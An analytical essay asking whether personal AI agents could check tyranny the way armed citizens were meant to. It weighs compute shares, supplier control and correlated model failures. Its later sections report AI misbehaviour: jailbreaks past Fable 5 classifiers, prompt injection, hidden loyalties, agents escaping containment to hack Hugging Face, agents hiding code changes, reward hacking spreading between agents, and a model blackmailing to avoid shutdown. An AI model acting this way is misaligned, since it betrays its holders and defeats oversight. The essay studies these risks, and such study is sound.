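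Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* distinguishes owning compute from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all of what they use from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for search, advertising and recommendations. Use matters more for the sum above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it for five leading developers, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In December 2025 the five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or between 38% and 51% of the roughly 12 to 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide.

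Nobody publishes a figure for the share of computing power that works for citizens, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough guess. OpenAI had around a billion users and split its compute about evenly between research and running its products. Half of its compute is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which is 5% to 7% of the world total, or about one chip for every 1,150 users. If the other four developers split theirs the same way, the five together would devote 19% to 26% of the world's compute to their customers. The 20% in the example is therefore about right for all customers but too high for citizens, because many customers are companies and governments. Zuckerberg complains in the Meta essay that most other labs build AI mainly for institutions.

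The guess might be too low because Epoch AI counts only the leading AI chips, which leaves out whatever phones, laptops and gaming computers could contribute, and because some of the compute outside the five developers serves ordinary people. But citizens possess hardly any of the compute that serves them, and the companies that possess it can use it for other things.

Each side's share of computing power depends mostly on money. Where everyone pays the same price for compute, that share equals the side's share of the spending. Zuckerberg's planned auction would work in much the same way, with extra compute going to whoever is willing to pay the most for it. If 100 million people each paid $20 a month for their agents, they would spend $24 billion a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion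 for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Money mattered in Madison's comparison too, because the ruler had to feed and pay every soldier, but a poor man with a musket counted for as much as a rich one, which isn't true of bidders at an auction.

Shares of compute can also change much faster than shares of a population. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a group that had 20% of the compute and added none would have about 6% a year later. Madison thought the people would see a dangerous army coming because it would take years to build, but they would have to watch data centres much more closely.

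### A hundredfold gain in efficiency

So far, a unit of compute has been worth the same to everybody. Zuckerberg doubts this will last. His essay describes a scenario in which an AI system improves its own efficiency enough to get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". Such a system, he writes, could run on a fraction of the world's compute and still outweigh everyone else combined.

His worry is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that the system has a share $f$ of all compute and is $m$ times as efficient as everyone else's. It outweighs the rest when

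$$m f > 1 - f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad f > \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

For $m = 100$, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. Diminishing returns don't change the threshold, because they reduce both sides' force by the same rule, but they do shrink the winner's margin.

All five developers were far above 1% at the end of 2025. The table shows, based on Epoch AI's central estimates, how large an efficiency advantage each developer would need to outweigh the rest of the world if it put all its computing power into one system.

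| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Efficiency advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11–15% | 6 to 8 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10–13% | 7 to 9 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7–10% | 9 to 12 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6–8% | 11 to 15 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4–5% | 19 to 25 times |

None of them needs anything like a hundredfold gain. Even the smallest would get there with 25-fold.

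Whether such an advantage is likely depends on how far ahead one developer can get. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. As a rough estimate, a developer two months ahead would therefore be about 1.5 times as efficient as its rivals and would need 40% of the world's compute to outweigh them all. At that pace, a hundredfold advantage would take a lead of 21 or 22 months. The danger in Zuckerberg's scenario therefore comes from self-improvement that runs many times faster than recent progress, or that stays secret for a long time. Naam doubts that self-improvement will cause a sudden leap in the near future, but if it does, one developer could outweigh all the others with a small share of the world's compute.

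Zuckerberg's first remedy is for several labs to achieve self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems check one another. He is rightly dissatisfied with it. If two such systems each had 10% of the compute and were 100 times as efficient as ordinary agents, each would have 1,000 units of effective computing power, while the remaining 80% of the compute would provide only 80. The two may well hold each other in check, but this would be a balance between great powers, because the rest of humanity would have under 4% of the total and could hardly affect the outcome.

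Zuckerberg's preferred remedy is for people to direct the "significant majority" of intelligence. Under his plan, the labs and cloud companies that share his aims would build so much compute that they could give self-improving systems enough to stay competitive and still commit most of it to people's own goals. But a majority of the compute could be a small minority of the intelligence, because by his own hundredfold figure a self-improving system would get 100 times as much intelligence from the same compute. If the labs gave 90% of the compute to people and 10% to such a system, people would direct 90 units of intelligence and the system 1,000, leaving people with about 8% of the total. For people to direct two thirds of the intelligence, the system would have to get less than half of one percent of the compute. Zuckerberg also argues that any lab that doesn't give its system a substantial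 amount of compute for self-improvement will fall behind, so a lab that gave only half a percent would presumably lose to one that gave more.

The plan could be repaired if the labs passed each gain in efficiency on to everyone's agents immediately. Then $m$ would multiply both sides of the ratio and cancel out, and a majority of the compute would again be a majority of the intelligence. Zuckerberg partly supports this when he says the most dangerous scenario is one where labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But a lab that shared every gain immediately would give up the two-month lead he considers so valuable, and it would have to trust its competitors to share their gains too. His plan for enforcing any of this has little detail. He says that labs should observe what their self-improving systems are aiming at, and should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they see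 signs of harm.

### Orwell's rule

George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* (Tribune, 19 October 1945) proposes that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be ages of despotism, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". Orwell thought tanks, battleships and bombing planes favoured despots, while rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades favoured the people. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which craftsmen could make almost anywhere. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition.

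He expected the atomic bomb to have the opposite effect, because only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort. He wrote that if it had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state.

By Orwell's rule, an AI agent is a democratic weapon in small numbers and a tyrannical one in large numbers. Its cost has three parts. Training a frontier model is expensive, like building a battleship, but copying the weights, where a developer has released them, costs far less than making an alarm clock. Running the agent is like buying ammunition, and the comparison with the rifle fits poorly here because an agent uses compute with every step it takes. Most people in a rich country can afford to run one agent, while running a million takes the budget of a government or a very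 large company.

Orwell wrote that a simple weapon gives claws to the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". The obvious answer to one person's agent is more agents, and the side with more compute can always supply them.

The rule itself is open to dispute. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, starts from a similar account, in which armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies and gunpowder gave power back to the masses. One reader objected that longbows, pikes and guns had broken the dominance of cavalry by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Cheap weapons clearly weren't enough by themselves. Another reader pointed to the Athenian trireme, a warship that depended on a crew of skilled rowers, most of them from the middle and lower classes. Warships were expensive, but the city's need for rowers may have helped to make Athens democratic. If so, the number of people needed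 to use a weapon matters more than its price, and agents would do little to support democracy because they need so few people. The post raises the concern that states may soon be able to produce weapons whether or not they have popular support.

### Falling prices and open weights

The best argument for counting agents as cheap under Orwell's rule is that their cost is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold fall. Across the tests, the cost fell by an average of about 13-fold a year. It falls about 75-fold a year just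 after a model first reaches a given score, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye note that test scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work. An agent on a long job also has to check its work and retry what fails, which adds to the cost.

People with no supplier also benefit. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier on several measures. Millions of people can therefore expect to run models at home within about a year that roughly match what only the leading companies can offer today.

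These facts help the armed citizens less than they seem to, because the other side's agents get cheaper too. If everyone's compute goes 13 times as far, citizens with 20% of it are still outmatched 4 to 1. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) makes a related point about business competition, arguing that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think because frontier models are also rapidly becoming cheaper to run at any given level. Citizens may also lag behind in methods. If the same result costs 13 times as much with year-old methods, citizens with 20% of the compute are outmatched by about 52 to 1. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since open models are part of the reason prices fall, but even a much smaller penalty for lagging would widen the gap.

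Cheap agents help most with jobs that take a fixed amount of work. A tenant who wants to know whether his lease allows a rent increase needs one competent reading of it. Once an agent can do that for a few cents, the landlord's thousand agents make no difference. But if the dispute goes further and each side's agents search for weaknesses in the other's case, the landlord's thousand agents do matter.

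## Owning a weapon versus being supplied with an agent

The third condition is that holders own the weapon and need no one's permission to use it. A rifle in a cupboard meets it almost completely. Its manufacturer doesn't know how often the owner fires it, can't change how it shoots, and can't disable it if the owner falls out with the government. Most personal agents fall far short of this condition because they are hosted agents, which run on a supplier's machines, and the supplier can refuse any request.

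### The chain behind a hosted agent

Suppose a woman asks her hosted agent to search her city's contracts for signs of corruption. The request succeeds only if several other parties do their part.

| What the agent depends on | Who controls it | What they can do to her |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, and governments that license exports | Refuse to sell chips to her supplier or her country, which leaves less compute to go round |
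| Data centre | The company that owns it, the electricity supplier and the local authorities | Slow her agent when capacity is short, or cut it off |
| Model weights | The developer | Keep the best model for chosen customers, or withdraw one she relies on |
| Account | The supplier | Refuse her because of who she is or where she lives, and keep a record of what she asks |
| Updates | The developer | Change how the agent behaves overnight |
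| Usage rules | The supplier, often under pressure from a government | Block her request, pass it to a weaker model, or tell the police about it |

The agent needs all six, so breaking any one link stops it. A ruler could disarm the users of hosted agents by writing to a few companies, whereas disarming Madison's half a million militiamen would have required searching their houses.

People accept this for sensible reasons. A hosted agent needs no expensive hardware at home, it improves without any effort from the holder, and the supplier fixes its security holes. The arrangement is a problem only if the agent is supposed to protect people from the supplier or from someone who can give the supplier orders.

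### How Anthropic rationed its strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. The model was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release. A public version followed in less than three months (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

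That release, on 9 June, came in two versions built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the selected partners, with some of the safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everybody, with smaller AI systems called classifiers checking each request for signs of danger. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

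The rate for individual users can be far from the average. Someone planning a holiday will probably never trigger the classifiers, while a biologist would have triggered them constantly, because at launch Anthropic had Fable 5 hand most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic also tells people who do routine security work to expect high rates of fallback. These exceptions matter more to the armed-citizen argument than the average does, because citizens resisting a government would want their agents to find flaws in surveillance systems and protect their own computers, and a classifier can't easily tell that work from crime.

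Anthropic had good reasons for this. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, because people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. If the classifiers also block many harmless requests, a user who gets slightly past them will usually reach something harmless. By launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and hadn't found one.

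One of the launch restrictions is harder to defend. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that the safeguards would be invisible for some requests about building AI systems. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model. Developers objected, and VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* reports that Anthropic admitted it had made the wrong tradeoff and moved toward a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

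Anthropic said these limits would affect few users, and it corrected the mistake. But the episode shows that a supplier can weaken an agent without telling the holder, which no gunsmith can do to a rifle someone already owns. An owner who doubts a rifle can also test it by firing it. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name. Some of them withheld their best test questions because Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days.

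### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and objects to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

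The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weights model, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order took the model away from everyone while leaving the reported ability freely available.

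Access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users therefore got back a slightly different agent, and the changes came out of talks between the company and the government.

Nothing suggests that the government was trying to disarm Americans. Anthropic's other models kept running, so people lost their best agent but still had a decent one. But the order shows how easily a government can cut off access to an agent. It took one letter, and Anthropic complied the same day even though it thought the order was a mistake.

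Competition between suppliers does a great deal to protect customers from a single company that treats them badly, because they can leave, but it does much less to protect them from a government that can pressure every company at once. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

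If the Amazon researchers had found an easy way to shut down hospitals, most people would have been glad that somebody could turn the model off. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and says this order didn't follow one. I think Anthropic is right about the process. But a better process wouldn't change who can turn the model off, and a ruler who ignores the law could use that power to disarm opponents.

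### Access and power in Meta's plan

Zuckerberg's plan would make the strongest AI available to far more people than Anthropic's April release did. The Meta essay says the auction for extra compute will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively value most. That may work well on an ordinary day, but the armed-citizen argument is about days when a great many people need their agents at once.

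Suppose there is enough spare compute to run 10 million extra agents, and on a normal day 8 million people want one. Everyone who wants an agent gets one at a low price. Then a political crisis begins and 50 million people want one. The price has to rise until 40 million of them give up, and a government won't have to give up because it can bid with tax money. Free users would keep whatever compute Meta gives them, but the essay doesn't specify how much that is. By contrast, people who already own rifles don't have to pay more for them in a crisis, although ammunition does get more expensive.

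The government would also get new models before the public, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that it might have "some period of advantage" in using the most advanced ones. This is sensible as a defence against hackers but odd as a check on the government, because the institution that citizens are supposed to restrain would always be a version ahead of them.

Meta's proposed private mode would help citizens more. If Meta can't see what people ask their agents, a ruler can't get it from Meta, which removes one of the powers in the table. Meta could still slow or refuse the service. The private mode is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's wish for labs to help the police identify people who misuse AI. Anthropic says it keeps data for 30 days partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, and a company that can't see any of the requests will find such attacks much harder to catch.

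Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but rejects most of the plan. Shimabukuro (2026) summarises his objection that a balance of power among a system's users differs from a balance of power over the system. If every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta is distributing access while keeping the power, which Goertzel calls "home ownership in a company town". Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* likewise argues that "access is not power".

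Taken literally, those four words are too strong. A tenant can use a good agent to win a dispute with his landlord even if Meta owns the agent. Access gives people power over anyone who can't take it away. Goertzel's objection still applies to disputes with Meta and with any government Meta has to obey, and those are the disputes Zuckerberg has in mind when he warns about tyranny and concentrated control.

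Meta could partly answer Goertzel by pointing to its open models, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it without Meta's permission. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, replies that Zuckerberg discusses models and applications but not the machines they run on, most of which belong to a few companies. Goodman cites a 2024 US Commerce Department report that found that access to compute was a significant chokepoint even for people who work with open models. How serious this constraint is depends on the size of the model.

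### Running a model yourself

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. People who run models at home usually compress each weight to about half a byte, so a model with 27 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Willison (2026) was running a model of that size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop in November. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Glimmer also runs on a personal computer.

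The best open models are much bigger. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters and needs about 370 gigabytes even when compressed. Few people have a machine that can run it, so most who want to use such a model have to rent a server. Renting restores one point of control, because the server's owner can refuse a customer or cut one off. But a customer who has the file can take it to another company, perhaps in another country, and the model will work the same way there, regardless of the developer's usage rules or updates.

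The holder gives up some quality in exchange. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model works at a computer's command line, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0, according to KOCPC. Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. On this one test, someone with GLM-5.2 therefore has a model that performs nearly as well as the one a Fable 5 user gets for a flagged request, with no supplier who can refuse the request. Models small enough to run on a home computer are further behind, by up to a year on the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier.

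Hugging Face found out in July how useful such a model can be. Agents later identified as OpenAI's broke into its systems, and its security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to work through. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent the material to leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker.

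The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. The attackers' data and the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left the company. The team also didn't have to wait for outside help. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the intrusion by the time OpenAI's teams got in touch.

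This is the best evidence in favour of owning an agent, but it comes from an unusually well-equipped victim. Hugging Face's whole business is AI models, and it had the hardware and staff to switch to another one during an emergency. It advises others to choose and test a model before anything goes wrong. It also says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, which is fair, because the safeguards that got in its way would also have hindered a criminal. A criminal with GLM-5.2 faces no such obstacle, and the police can't switch that model off any more than a ruler can.

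Owned models also go out of date quickly. A musket made in 1775 was still useful in 1795, but a two-year-old model is much weaker than a current one. Holders therefore depend on a few companies to keep publishing new weights. Meta paused its open releases before resuming them in August. American holders who choose GLM-5.2 rely on a company in Beijing, and Zuckerberg argues that the United States shouldn't restrict such foreign models, because that would centralise AI.

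### Gunpowder

American militiamen also depended on foreign suppliers. They owned their muskets, but the colonies made very little gunpowder. In October 1774 the British government banned the export of arms and powder to the colonies.

Its officials in America moved to seize the powder already there. On 1 September 1774 Thomas Gage, the general who governed Massachusetts, sent about 260 soldiers to a powder house outside Boston, where they took 250 half-barrels. The news grew into a rumour that the British had started killing people, and thousands of armed men set out towards Boston. This became known as the Powder Alarm. In Virginia, on the night of 20 April 1775, the royal governor had marines remove fifteen half-barrels from the magazine at Williamsburg, later the site of the spring gun. Patrick Henry marched on the town with a militia company and turned back only after receiving £330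 for the powder.

In August 1775 George Washington learned that his army outside Boston had only enough gunpowder for about nine shots per man. The historian Orlando Stephenson later added up all the powder available to the Americans from the start of the war through 1777.

| Source of the powder | Pounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imported ready-made | 1,454,210 | 62% |
| Made in America from imported saltpetre, the main ingredient | 698,245 | 30% |
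| Made from American saltpetre | 115,000 | 5% |
| In the colonies when the war began | 80,000 | 3% |

About 92% of the gunpowder depended on imports, much of it from France. Madison's arithmetic doesn't account for this. If his half a million militiamen had shared only the 195,000 pounds that didn't depend on imports, each would have had about six ounces. At forty shots to the pound, that is roughly 15 shots per man for two and a half years of war.

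Armed citizens therefore never fully met the third condition either. They owned the weapon but depended on others for the supplies it used, much as someone with a downloaded model depends on others for compute. But the holder of a hosted agent is worse off in two ways.

One difference is that a farmer could store a pound of gunpowder at home for years, and the towns around Boston had withdrawn their own share from the powder house before Gage's soldiers arrived. Nobody can store an hour of a data centre's time, so the closest equivalent is to own the chips.

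The other difference is that seizing powder took soldiers, who had to march to one building at a time in public. The seizures in Massachusetts and Virginia brought more armed men onto the roads. Switching off everybody's agent would also cause an uproar, but a ruler could instead have the supplier slow the agents of a few thousand troublesome people, or quietly give them a weaker model. Judging by the testers' trouble with Fable 5, those people might never be able to prove it.

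### What it would take to own an agent

For the purposes of the armed-citizen argument, people own an agent if it would keep working even if both the supplier and the government wanted it to stop. They need a copy of the weights on their own drive, a machine with enough memory to run the model, electricity, and software that works without a login. They also need enough skill to fix the agent when it breaks and a way to get newer models. Many laptop owners could do this today with a small model. Nobody outside Anthropic can do it with Mythos 5, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights.

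GLM-5.2 is in between. Commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether small organisations had any hope of defending themselves like this, and another replied that four Sparks would be enough. The Spark is a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so four have 512, and the model needs about 370. At the launch price of about $4,000 each, four would cost about $16,000. That is too much for most households, but a hundred households could share the machines for about $160 each if they were willing to take turns. This would be much like keeping a town powder house, with the same drawback that soldiers would know where to find it.

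## Whether an agent serves the person who holds it

The fourth condition of the armed-citizen argument is that the weapon serves whoever holds it. Armed citizens never had to question this, because a rifle has no aims and takes no orders from its maker. A hundred households running GLM-5.2 on their own machines would have an agent that no supplier could switch off, but they didn't train the model, and owning its weights doesn't let them predict how it will behave.

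An AI agent can fail to serve its holder in four ways. It may follow its supplier's rules against the holder's wishes, an outsider may turn it against the holder, someone may have trained a hidden loyalty into it, or it may have acquired aims nobody chose.

### Whose wishes the agent follows

Suppliers are open about having rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, and calls itself the "final authority" on them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training two models on different documents of this kind can give them different values, even when their later alignment training is identical.

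Zuckerberg objects to suppliers imposing their values. The Meta essay describes a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He wants each person's agent to share that person's goals instead, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Those boundaries are usually sensible, since they also restrain other people's agents. But rulers make the law, and an oppressive ruler will make resistance illegal. An agent that stays within the law would then stop helping at about the point when Madison expected the militia to resist.

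A supplier's interests can also affect what an agent tells people. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some AI systems play down controversies about their creators. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall doubts that you can count on your agent to lodge a complaint against the company that built its model.

Outsiders can turn an agent against its holder because it reads emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, some of which are meant to mislead it. Hall had an AI system recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. Its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped them. A thief has to take a rifle from its owner, but an outsider can redirect an agent while it still appears to be working for its holder.

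A hidden loyalty is an objective in the model that favours a particular person or group and takes effect only under secret conditions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a narrow hidden loyalty can escape audits, which is a reason to doubt a clean audit, though not evidence that any supplier has planted such a loyalty. For armed citizens, the worst version would be a loyalty to the ruler that stays dormant until people rise against him.

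Agents can also acquire bad aims by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the AISI incident and three others partly to weak security and partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a change to code. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, explains how training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

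An agent's behaviour can also shift while it works. When Hall's team gave agents repetitive, grinding tasks, the agents more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Hall doesn't think they were conscious or rebelling, but an agent that matches its holder's politics at first may not match them later.

### A million guns and a million agents

Suppose that a million people own guns, and that each gun independently has a 1% chance of failing on the day its owner needs it. On average 10,000 guns will fail. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is

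$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 99.5,$$

so the number of failures will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. About 990,000 guns will work, and no ruler could plan a crackdown around the rest.

Now suppose a million agents run on the same model, which has a 1% chance of containing a fatal fault. The average number of failures is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that no agent fails and a 1% chance that all of them do. The second outcome is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts many devices at once because they share a part.

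If an agent fails 1% of the time, a tenant who wants help with a lease has the same chance of getting it whether agents fail independently or all at once. The difference matters greatly to people trying to restrain a ruler, because they need a great many agents to work on the same day. A ruler can also look for a shared fault. Sabotaging a million rifles requires access to each one, but finding one fault could be enough to sabotage a million agents. A corrupted agent might also report its holder to the police, whereas a jammed rifle is merely useless.

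Guns of the same model can share faults too. Many American soldiers' M16 rifles jammed in Vietnam in the 1960s, partly because the army had changed the gunpowder. But the rifles jammed one at a time, and cleaning helped. Software can fail in many places within hours. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

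### Whether several suppliers would help

Using different models would make it less likely that every agent fails. Suppose that half of the million agents come from one supplier and half from another, and that each supplier's model has a 1% chance of a fatal fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that every agent fails drops from 1% to 0.01%. The chance that at least half fail rises from 1% to about 2%, but armed citizens should accept that trade, since half a million working agents are far better than none.

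Any tendency to share faults eats into this benefit quickly. If each model fails with probability $p$, and the correlation between the two failures is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 900. That is about eleven times what it would be if the faults were independent, but still about a ninth of the chance that a single supplier fails.

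Nobody has measured this correlation for fatal faults, but several studies have compared models' ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More worryingly, so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

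Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. A holder who used both for safety might have been relying on two nearly identical models.

Voting among models therefore helps less than you might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Knight and Leveson found long ago that programs people had written independently also often failed on the same inputs, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

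*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the measured similarity between models can almost disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. This is a serious problem for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would make the same error on each one. A high correlation may therefore show only that the events were hard to predict.

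Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, partly avoid this problem. They compare the errors shared by each pair of models with how often other models give the same wrong answers. On their scale, 0 means no more shared error than chance and 1 means the most possible. Across 38 models and ten tests, the pairs whose writing was most alike averaged 0.167, and the least alike averaged 0.086. Choosing models with dissimilar writing therefore removes only about half of the excess shared error.

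The benefit of a second supplier also depends on the kind of failure. It helps most against a hidden loyalty that one company planted, since a rival has no reason to plant the same one. It helps much less against a government that can give every supplier in the country the same order. Accidental bad aims probably fall in between, because the companies train their models on much of the same public text with similar methods.

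### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it used a forbidden trick to pass the faulty test.

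In Vaid's first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for most of Vaid's results. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a cheat the automated check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. With one, the shares were 86% and 58%.

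Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

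A militia has a similar weakness, since men who see their neighbours run may run too, but a fault in one rifle doesn't spread to the others. But Vaid's results don't show that one bad agent would corrupt a whole country's agents. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

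Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This is a good reason to mix models, because resistant agents could slow the spread of cheating and warn the others. But it would be unwise to rely on one brand for this, because in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

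### How well alignment training carries over

A rifle that shoots straight at a target will shoot straight in a battle, but an agent that behaves well in training may not behave well in use, because it will meet situations that its training didn't cover. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calling this the fundamental challenge of alignment. It is a particular problem for the armed-citizen argument, which is about a political emergency. Developers can simulate such an emergency but have probably never seen their agents face a real one.

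Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

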